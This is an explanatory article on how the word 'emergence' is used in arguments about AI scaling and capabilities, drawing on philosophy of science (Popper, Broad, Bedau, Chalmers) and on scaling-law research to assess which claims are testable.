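# Unfalsifiable uses of emergence in arguments about AI capabilities and risk

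## What "emergence" refers to in AI, and what makes a claim testable

Emergence generally means the appearance of properties in a large or complex system that its individual parts lack. AI researchers borrowed the word from physics and philosophy. Since about 2022, they have mainly debated whether larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, and whether those abilities can be predicted. Some people expect whatever today's systems cannot do to emerge in larger ones. Others maintain that real understanding has not emerged and will not, because something essential is missing. People also use the term to argue that AI is dangerous, or that it is not. Any of these positions can be worded so that no observation would count against it.

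### One curve and two readings

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives higher probability to the tokens that follow in a large body of text. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training.

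Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Researchers summarise the trend in a scaling law, whose simplest form is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants estimated from earlier training runs. But people usually want to know whether a model can do a particular task, and they measure that with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that scores on individual tasks change much less smoothly than the loss.

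Scores on a well-known benchmark show how unevenly performance can improve as models grow. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, gave the test to three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind. The model with 1 billion parameters scored 25%, the one with 7 billion scored 26%, and the one with 70 billion scored 68%.

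Scale optimists hold that more compute, data and parameters, with known methods, will produce the abilities still lacking. They infer from the curve that a score near chance today is no reason to expect one tomorrow, because the 7-billion-parameter model's score gave no sign of the jump to 68%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew roughly this conclusion in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* when they called the tasks that models still fail "prime candidates for future emergence".

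A missing-ingredient sceptic holds that current methods lack something essential to intelligence which scale will not supply. This sceptic concludes from the same three numbers that all three programs are doing the same kind of thing. On this view, the largest has only learned more of the statistical regularities in its training text, enough to pass an exam written for people.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds this pattern throughout the field and traces it to a disagreement over whether intelligence is one universal capacity or many unrelated ones. This division roughly matches the one between optimists and sceptics. Failures divide people in the same way. When a model cannot plan or reason about causes, one camp concludes that it needs more scale or data, and the other that its design is fundamentally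 unsuited to the task. If both camps can fit successes and failures alike into their existing views, the three scores contribute little to either argument.

### Four uses of "emergent"

Part of the problem is that "emergent" has several meanings. In *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) counted at least four in research on large language models (LLMs). Two of these are opposites, since one refers to a property that nobody trained the model to have and the other to a property that the model learned from its training data. The second, as they note, is simply a learned property, and it plays little part in arguments about scale. Three of their meanings do matter in those arguments, as does a fourth from complexity science.

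The most common sense of "emergence" is comparative: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues defined the term this way in 2022, and "emergent ability" has usually meant this in machine learning since. Answering multiple-choice exam questions by letter is emergent in this sense in the Chinchilla family. But such a claim applies only to particular models, and the size at which an ability appears depends on how the models were trained. Hendrycks and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on such questions at 175 billion parameters, but within about a percentage point of chance at 13 billion and below. UnifiedQA, which has only 11 billion parameters but was further trained on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%.

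"Emergent" can also mean sudden and unpredicted. The usual example is three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. This meaning combines two claims, that performance jumps with scale and that nobody predicted the jump, and either can be true without the other. Rogers and Luccioni doubt that we know whether performance jumps, because developers train so few models of intermediate size that a smooth rise could easily go unnoticed.

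"Emergence" can also refer to abilities that nobody explicitly trained for. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input, although its developers had not specifically trained it to do so. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not trained for" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the developers did not know what their data contained. For example, ChatGPT produces plausible chess moves, many of them illegal, which it may have learned from the many chess transcripts on the web. "Not trained for" may also mean that the data held nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, which is a far stronger claim. Establishing this would require searching the training data, which most companies keep secret, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method for this even where the data are open.

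The complexity-science sense of emergence concerns what happens inside the network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for cases in which a system has reorganised so that a few coarse-grained variables, which summarise many microscopic ones, are enough to predict what it does. Pressure and density do this for a fluid. Their possible example among language models is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, and this finding did not involve comparing models of different sizes or observing a jump in performance. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example because another study described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics, and the evidence that the network relies on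 it to choose moves was weak.

Abrupt improvement and emergence in the physicist's sense can each occur without the other. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last piece is in place. Its performance jumps when that piece is added, but no new level of organisation has formed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) likewise conclude in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

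An argument that mixes different meanings of "emergence" can reach strong conclusions from little evidence. Someone might correctly say that the Chinchilla scores show an ability emerging, then infer in turn that it came without warning, that nobody taught it to the model, and that the network must have developed an understanding of its own. Each step changes the meaning of "emerged" and needs its own evidence. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, suspect that the ability came late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, which would still give the model some examples to learn from.

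Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that nothing emerged, and that the large model therefore has nothing the small one lacked, because a different way of scoring turns the sudden jump into a smooth rise. The gap between 26% and 68% remains even if the rise is smooth.

CSET records public instances of both. A voice-over on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", which presents a failure of prediction as a kind of initiative by the machine. The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, but the dispute was only over whether the abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably.

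CSET also points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the broad complex-systems sense, because programmers specify the learning procedure rather than the resulting abilities. A sceptic can accept this without accepting any claim about what larger models will do.

### What makes a claim testable

A claim can be untestable even when its terms are clearly defined. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called a theory falsifiable if at least one conceivable observation contradicts it. He called such observations the theory's potential falsifiers, and held that a theory conveys information about the world only by ruling them out. For example, "All swans are white" rules out a black swan anywhere, at any time.

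The claim "some ability that models now lack will appear at some scale" would be confirmed by one new ability in one larger model. No run of failures can refute it, because there is always a larger model that nobody has built. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes this point with "unicorns exist", a claim of the same logical form. Finding no unicorn in one place doesn't rule out unicorns elsewhere. The claim about models becomes testable if whoever makes it specifies the ability, the test, the passing score and the largest amount of compute allowed. A model that used that much compute and failed the test would then refute it. Popper also required people to set the criteria of refutation before making the observation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

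A prediction that scaling will produce an ability can be refuted only if it says how much scale is enough. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and that its developers suggested its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a change of architecture. That result would have refuted a sceptic's claim that no model of this design would ever beat chance. It would also have confirmed an optimist's claim that some scale would suffice, but a failure by PaLM would not have refuted that claim, because a larger model might still have succeeded.

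The sceptic's general claim, that scale will never produce real understanding, has a better logical form because it is universal, like the claim about swans. A single system with real understanding would refute it, but only if the sceptic has said what performance would show real understanding. If the sceptic responds to each success by deciding that the test did not require understanding after all, no result could refute the claim.

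Popper listed such changes of definition among four standard ways of saving a theory from any result. The others are to add a hypothesis made up for the purpose, to doubt the experimenter, and to doubt the competence of the theoretician. He concluded that whether a theory is falsifiable depends both on its wording and on what its defenders do when a prediction fails.

### Who or what to blame when a prediction fails

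Defenders of a theory have some latitude when a prediction fails, often legitimately, because a theory seldom yields a prediction on its own. It also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments or the test conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere.

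A model can know the right answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to give the letter next to it, so the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model's score of 26% does not prove that it knows none of the subject matter. When Lieberum and colleagues scored the models on the text of the answers instead of the letters, the 7-billion model rose to 32%, while the 70-billion model scored 65%. They then wrote multiple-choice questions that required no factual knowledge, only picking out the option that matched a given token, and only the 70-billion model beat chance. So the smaller model had some of the knowledge but could not express it in the required form.

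Popper's rule is that an added hypothesis is acceptable if the theory rules out more with it than without it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and blamed an auxiliary assumption, proposing that there was an unseen planet. This was reasonable because the new explanation had consequences that could have turned out false. Astronomers calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. "The model was too small" and "the questions must have been in the training data" can also be hypotheses of this sort, but they become excuses when the person offering them does not say how large a model would be large enough, or which new questions the model should fail.

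Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought that we should judge a whole series of such repairs together. In his account, a research programme has a hard core, which its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain results that other people have already found.

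Lakatos's account fits the dispute over scale rather well. The optimist's hard core is that known methods suffice, and the protective belt consists of assumptions about data quality, length of training and the wording of prompts. The sceptic's core is that an ingredient is missing, and the belt consists of claims about which tasks require it. By Lakatos's standard, both sides can keep their cores after a bad result, but they are judged on whether they have been predicting results or explaining them afterwards. The standard's weakness is that it sets no deadline, so a programme that has degenerated for years may still recover.

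### Evidence as a comparison

The Bayesian account of evidence drops the search for a decisive refutation and compares two rival claims directly. For an observation E and rivals H₁ and H₂, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The term on the left is the odds between the claims after the observation, and the term at the far right is the odds before it. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. If the ratio is 1, the odds do not change, however striking the observation. The rise from 26% to 68% favours the optimist only against a sceptic who thought such a rise unlikely. It does not favour the optimist against a sceptic who always expected exam scores to climb with more training text and denies only that the scores show understanding.

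The formula also penalizes vague claims. The probabilities that a claim gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a claim that fits every outcome has to spread its probability thinly, and it loses support relative to a rival that put most of its probability on what happened. Unbounded claims fare better under the formula than under Popper's criterion. If an optimist says how likely the ability is to appear at each successive scale, every failure reduces support for the claim, even though no single failure refutes it. Popper would not have accepted this approach, because he denied that evidence can make a theory even probable.

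A claim can fail these tests and still be true. Unicorns may exist, and some larger model may acquire the missing ability. The claim about a missing ingredient may also be true. Popper thought that untestable claims could be meaningful and that some become testable later. His example was Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it. Later astronomers worked out how to test it.

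## Weak and strong emergence in philosophy of science

Philosophers argued about emergence for more than a century before machine-learning researchers took up the word. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, as when two forces push on the same object, from causes that together produce something of a different kind. He called effects of the second kind heteropathic. One of his examples was water, whose properties he could not trace to those of hydrogen and oxygen. According to Hilbert and Sartenaer's *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, George Henry Lewes, another English philosopher, introduced the word "emergent" for such effects in 1875.

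### Broad's claim about chemistry

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most careful early account of emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He asked why living bodies and chemical compounds behave so differently from other matter, and compared three kinds of answer.

Some biologists tried to explain living bodies by saying that they contain a special component, an "entelechy", which is a non-material agent that directs their growth. Broad thought this possible but unsatisfactory, because nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse the way chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change.

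The mechanistic answer is that the behaviour of the whole follows from its parts and general laws. Someone who has never seen a clock can use the laws of mechanics and a description of its springs and wheels to predict how it will run.

In Broad's "theory of emergence", no special component explains a whole's emergent properties, and nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately and in wholes of other kinds. The parts and their arrangement still determine these properties, so anything with the same parts in the same arrangement will have them. But people can discover the connection only by examining a sample of the whole. Broad offered silver chloride as a likely example, adding that this was true "so far as we know".

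To separate emergence from ordinary ignorance, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can perceive the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, he could not predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. In either case, Broad thought, the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like. He could work out what would happen in the nose and nerves, but not that a smell would accompany it.

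Broad's claims about silver chloride and the smell of ammonia differ in what could refute them. The claim that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride is universal, so a single successful deduction would refute it. Broad also saw that nobody could prove it, because a failure to deduce something may always be due to poor mathematics or ignorance of the microscopic structure. His claim about the smell rests on a conceptual argument that a description of moving particles never contains a smell, so no calculation in physics could count against it.

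### What quantum mechanics did to the claim

Physicists were working out quantum mechanics, the modern theory of matter at atomic scale, when Broad's book appeared. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the theory to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule. Hydrogen is a much simpler case than silver chloride, but such a deduction would be impossible if chemical bonding were emergent in Broad's sense.

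The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that such advances brought down the movement. In his view, scientific evidence went against the emergentists' claim about nature, but they had made no philosophical mistake.

Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this historical claim. They found no text from the period in which anyone treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several in which writers welcomed it as support. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that life was "an elementary fact that cannot be explained". Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical criticism instead. One complaint was that emergentists gave no reason to believe their doctrine and seemed proud of giving none. Samuel Alexander, for example, wrote that the existence of emergent qualities "admits no explanation".

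Hilbert and Sartenaer may well be right about why philosophers lost interest, but they set aside whether emergentism is false. The 1927 calculation counted against Broad's suggestion about chemistry, whether or not anyone drew that conclusion at the time, but no result could count against Alexander's version if its defenders treat every lack of an explanation as a fact to be accepted.

The chemical case is still not completely settled. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, have the same atoms in different structures. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes the long-standing problem that they also have the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for a system's energy that is used in quantum mechanics to derive the system's behaviour. The structure of a molecule therefore cannot be strictly derived from quantum mechanics.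 This does little to support Broad's own version, however, because he allowed his archangel to know how the parts are arranged.

Whether a deduction is possible also depends on the starting theory. The philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out in 1952 that in classical physics the thermal properties of solids are not sums of the properties of their parts, but in quantum theory they presumably are. A claim that a property is emergent in Broad's sense is therefore incomplete without a specified lower-level theory.

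### Anderson's "More Is Different"

Many scientists who now speak of emergence reject Broad's position. In *More Is Different*, the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including our minds and bodies. He objected only to the common assumption that someone who knew these laws could reconstruct everything else from them, and wrote that "Psychology is not applied biology".

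Anderson's main example was broken symmetry. The laws governing the atoms in a magnet favour no direction in space, yet below a certain temperature the atoms line up and magnetise the whole piece of metal in one direction. Anderson used such cases to explain how a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. He made clear that he was not claiming that larger systems obey different fundamental laws.

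Wei and colleagues traced their 2022 definition of emergence in language models to Anderson's essay, from which they took the idea that a large enough change in quantity can bring new behaviour. Anderson's argument gives no method for predicting which quantities will do this, or at what size.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

The philosopher Mark Bedau turned this more modest idea into a definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. For a closed system with fixed rules, the only external condition is the starting state.

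Bedau illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change at the same moment according to two rules:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

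The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five living cells. Here is one full cycle, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the cell in the top row and the leftmost cell in the third row each have only one living neighbour, so they die. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one in the fourth row, have exactly three living neighbours and come alive.

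From step 1 to step 2, the cell at the left of the second row dies because it has one living neighbour, and the second cell in the third row dies because it has four. In the next change, two cells die because they have one living neighbour each. In the last, one cell dies because it has one living neighbour and another because it has four. Two new cells come alive in each change, so the number of living cells stays at five. At step 4 the original shape has returned, one cell further down and one cell further right.

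Neither rule refers to movement, and no cell moves. But anyone who has worked through these four steps can easily predict the glider's path. On an otherwise empty grid, it will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 cells further right at step 4,000, and nobody needs to simulate all 4,000 steps to know that. A lone glider's path is therefore not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

His own example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and gliders, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would grow forever. People ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, there was no quicker way to find out.

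A claim of weak emergence can turn out to be wrong if someone finds a shortcut. Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation, only good evidence from people's experience with such patterns. The result for Life as a whole is stronger, because Conway proved that gliders and other patterns can be arranged to form a computer that can run any algorithm. A theorem about computers then implies that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

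Some philosophers think this is a fact about us more than about the world. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Jessica Wilson objected in 2013 that a notion of emergence based on what people cannot derive concerns only knowledge. Bedau had anticipated this objection and held that emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate the R pentomino, though it would do so faster than we do.

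### Strong emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers is the usual source for the contrast between weak and strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, which is close to Broad's notion. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles, and a glider meets this looser definition. In an older note attached to the paper, he accepted that this makes emergence partly "a psychological property", since people differ in what they find surprising. Bedau's definition does not have this consequence.

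Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. One reason is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Another is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. He accepts that in our world the state of a brain determines the person's experience, but he thinks extra laws of nature are needed to connect the two, much as Broad thought about the smell of ammonia.

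He also distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. If consciousness is an emergent quality with no effects, every particle in the brain moves exactly as physics predicts. If there is emergent behaviour, some particles move differently because they belong to a certain kind of whole. Philosophers call this downward causation.

The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised the best-known objection to downward causation. Suppose a decision is an emergent property of someone's brain and makes their arm move. If physics gives a complete account of physical causes, the brain's physical state at that moment is already enough to make the arm move, which leaves nothing for the decision to cause. A defender of downward causation can reply that the decision is identical to the physical state, which gives up emergence, or that physics is incomplete, which comes close to a dualism of mind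 and matter. Hilbert and Sartenaer note that the philosopher Stephen Pepper posed much the same dilemma in 1926.

Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in downward causation but knows of no compelling example. He suggests that the most likely place to find one is quantum measurement, which on some interpretations follows a special law. Bedau is more critical of strong emergence, which he calls "uncomfortably like magic." He points out that its defenders in the 1990s kept citing the same few scientific papers, then about 25 years old.

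### Carroll and Parola's classification

Both definitions of weak emergence leave something vague, either how surprising a property must be or which derivations count as simulations. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to do without surprise altogether. They start from two theories of the same system, a detailed micro theory and a simpler macro theory, each with its own states and its own rule for how states change. A map Φ turns each micro state a into a macro state. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if

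Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a)),

where E_micro and E_macro move the micro and macro states forward by the same amount of time. The equation means that the order of the two operations makes no difference, at least approximately and within some range of conditions.

One can find the glider's position after four steps by applying Conway's rules to every cell, or by taking its starting position and moving it one cell down and one to the right. Both methods give the same answer, even though the second ignores the individual cells. Krakauer and colleagues have this kind of coarse-graining in mind for language models.

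Carroll and Parola then sort cases by the sort of relation that connects the two levels.

| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A map exists, but the micro theory has no natural division into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each macro part consists of particular micro parts, and a short formula connects them | The density of a fluid from its particles |
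| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, except that the map needs something close to a full list of cases | A glider from the cells of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro items depend on widely scattered micro parts | A treaty, in a theory of international relations |
| 3, augmented | The macro theory has extra variables that the micro state does not fix | Consciousness, in Chalmers's theory |

Types 0 to 2 are all forms of weak emergence, because the micro state determines everything. Types 1a and 1b differ in the length of the shortest program that could carry out the map, a criterion that replaces surprise. The glider therefore counts as emergent here for a reason unrelated to how hard its path is to predict.

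Type 3 corresponds to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola argue that if a micro theory correctly describes the parts, it already predicts what any collection of them will do. The macro behaviour is therefore not strongly emergent if it matches those predictions, and any mismatch means that the micro theory is wrong or incomplete. To allow for strong emergence, they add a term to the equation for each particle, multiplied by a factor σ that is zero in experiments with a few particles and non-zero only in special arrangements, such as a brain. They stress that current physics gives no reason to expect such a term.

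Written this way, strong emergence is a claim about how particles move. The claim is testable if its defender says in which arrangements σ differs from zero and how large the effect is. A defender who doesn't specify σ can answer every failed search by saying that the arrangement was wrong. Carroll and Parola's argument does not apply to the view that consciousness has no effects, because on that view the physical predictions are all correct.

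### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that most talk of emergence had no content. He noted that the usual definition, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. He accepted the verb in claims such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms" if a specific model of those interactions followed, since people could then judge the model. But he objected to the noun as an explanation in its own right, because someone who hears that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions.

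Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to test whether the meaning changes. "Reasoning is an emergent property of neural networks" becomes "Reasoning is a property of neural networks", and it is hard to say what has been lost. He also suggested replacing "emergence" with "magic", because he thought both words make people feel they have understood something when they have not.

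Readers objected from the start, and the argument continued eighteen years later in *Is Emergence Magic?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One reply is that the word rules out some explanations even if it does not supply one. Calling the order in an ant colony emergent denies that a central planner produces it, and calling life emergent denies that it needs a designer. Broad's use of the word likewise ruled out an entelechy. This is a real but modest claim, since it leaves open what did produce the order.

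Another reply is that "emergent" describes a relation between levels, which some properties have and others lack. When a reader offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and that this was the problem. A second reader disagreed, because a piece of metal that does not superconduct consists of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new appears. A third suggested that Yudkowsky had meant ordinary conductivity, which is also absent at the lowest level. They could have avoided much of this disagreement by saying which property and which two levels they meant.

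Critics also complained that he had picked weak opponents. He did not discuss Bedau's definition, which had been in print for ten years. One of his defenders searched for the phrase "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on emergence, called it "something magical". Johnson may have meant this figuratively, since he then described ants following simple rules. Still, the loose usage was common enough to deserve criticism. The same defender pointed out that a better definition does not answer a complaint about how people use the word.

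Yudkowsky's test separates these uses well. If we delete "weakly emergent" from a statement about the R pentomino's final size, we lose the claim that there is no shortcut to finding it. If we delete "emergent" from "three-digit addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3", we lose the claim that smaller models cannot do it. But the word adds nothing when people use it to explain why a network can reason, or why a larger one will.

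### What the two notions rule out in a neural network

A trained language model computes its output from the input text and its parameters, using multiplication, addition and a few other fixed operations. If the program picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities, the random numbers are another input. Anyone with all these inputs and enough time could repeat the calculation and get the same text.

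Strong emergence in the model's behaviour would therefore require an output that departs from this calculation. That claim is testable, but hardly anyone who talks about emergent abilities means it, and engineers who found such a departure would look for a hardware or software fault. Chalmers listed connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among the systems whose emergent properties can be deduced from the lower level. Whether a network could be conscious is a separate question. If consciousness is a strongly emergent quality with no effects, it would not change any output, so no benchmark score could reveal it.

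Weak emergence fits much better. The starting weights, the training data, the rule for adjusting the weights and any random choices made during training together determine what the trained model can do. For most abilities, nobody knows how to derive the result from these without carrying out the training. The R pentomino is similar, and nobody has proved in either case that no shortcut exists.

Weakly emergent abilities can be predictable. Most random starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life soon produce a glider. Bedau points out that anyone can measure how often this happens by running many of them, then use that frequency to predict the next batch. This doesn't require deriving the frequency from the game's rules. Scaling laws for loss are similar, since researchers fit them to earlier training runs.

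Weak emergence also does not imply sudden change. Bedau's other example is a simulated population of creatures that search for food and pass on their genes with occasional mutations. When the experimenters fixed the mutation rate, they found a fairly sharp transition. At rates below about 0.001 the population tended to keep one strategy, and at rates well above 0.01 it became a changing mixture of unrelated strategies. When they let the rate evolve, it drifted down towards the transition over tens of thousands of time steps. Bedau counts such evolutionary patterns as weakly emergent, and the same system shows both abrupt and gradual change.

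An optimist who establishes that a network's abilities are weakly emergent has learned nothing about which ability will come next, or at what scale. The sceptic gains just as little from the absence of strong emergence. Conway's Game of Life has only two rules and can run any algorithm, so the fact that a network only does arithmetic does not rule out complex abilities. Critics such as John Searle and Roger Penrose, who hold that no computation is enough for a mind, need a further argument for that claim. The Game of Life does not help the optimist much either. Conway had to work out by hand how to arrange gliders into a computer, and training may not find the weights that would give a network a particular ability, even if such weights exist.

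## The claim that scale will produce new abilities

Scale optimists argue that training will find weights that give a network the abilities it now lacks, provided that developers use enough compute and data. Their argument has four steps:

1. More compute lowers the loss.
2. To reach a low loss, a model has to compress its training text, replacing long lists of cases with shorter rules that cover them.
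3. The best way to compress the text is to model whatever produced it, including the people who wrote it and the world they were writing about.
4. A network that models these things will have abilities that smaller networks lack.

Researchers have measured the first step many times. The other three are inferences, with some direct evidence for the third.

### The historical case

Many optimists also rely on the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play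 succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton generalises from past cases and does not name any ability that will come next. He also sets no time limit, since his claim is about what matters "in the long run", so a field in which hand-built knowledge still leads today is not a counterexample. The lesson does not favour language models in particular, because Sutton credits search and learning in general. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Sutton as unconvinced by large language models.

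### What the loss curve predicts

The first step of the argument rests on the scaling law L = a·C^(−k), which relates loss L to compute C. If k is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen applied such a formula to real models in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. With k at 0.048, he put GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 and calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower it to about 1.24. He then asked what abilities such a drop would bring, and answered that he didn't know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

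He could not have learned this from the formula, which relates compute to the average loss over every token in the test text and has no term for arithmetic, planning or any other ability. Two models with the same loss could be good at different things. An ability that any reader would notice may also hardly affect the average. Gwern compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" with one that always picks the right pronoun, and puts the difference at less than 0.02 bits per character.

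The formula also cannot hold at every scale. Writers choose some words unpredictably, so even a perfect model would have some loss. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives the curve DeepMind's researchers fitted for Chinchilla, which includes a constant of 1.69 for this unavoidable loss. On that curve, a model trained with 10^24 operations has a loss of about 1.91. Ten times the compute lowers it to about 1.85, which cuts the total loss by only 3.5% but the part above 1.69 by 30%.

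### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a short version of the second and third steps in a March 2023 interview with Patel. He said that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that a model must work out what in the world produces the statistics of text before it can compress them. He thought this might even take models beyond human performance, because a model that had learned how people's characteristics shape what they do could extrapolate to what someone wiser than any real person would do.

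Gwern describes how a model might get there during training. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. Gwern thinks the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character in a story is still alive.

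He uses arithmetic to explain why a model would learn rules instead of memorising examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so memorising is easier at first. But the internet contains far more sums, and after enough examples the general method becomes the most compact way to predict them all.

Gwern himself had long found this reasoning hard to believe. He called it "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction" and compared it to a magic trick. The argument is most persuasive for a perfect predictor, which would have to answer every trick question correctly. But a real model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's performance, rather than the argument, persuaded him.

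The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this reasoning the compression hypothesis and point to a gap in it (*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, 2024). Its defenders take statistical learning theory to show that models that do well on unseen data are the simplest ones that fit the training data. They then assume that the simplest model must be something like a simulation of the world. But the theory measures simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of functions can divide into two groups in every possible way, and this definition makes no reference to the world.

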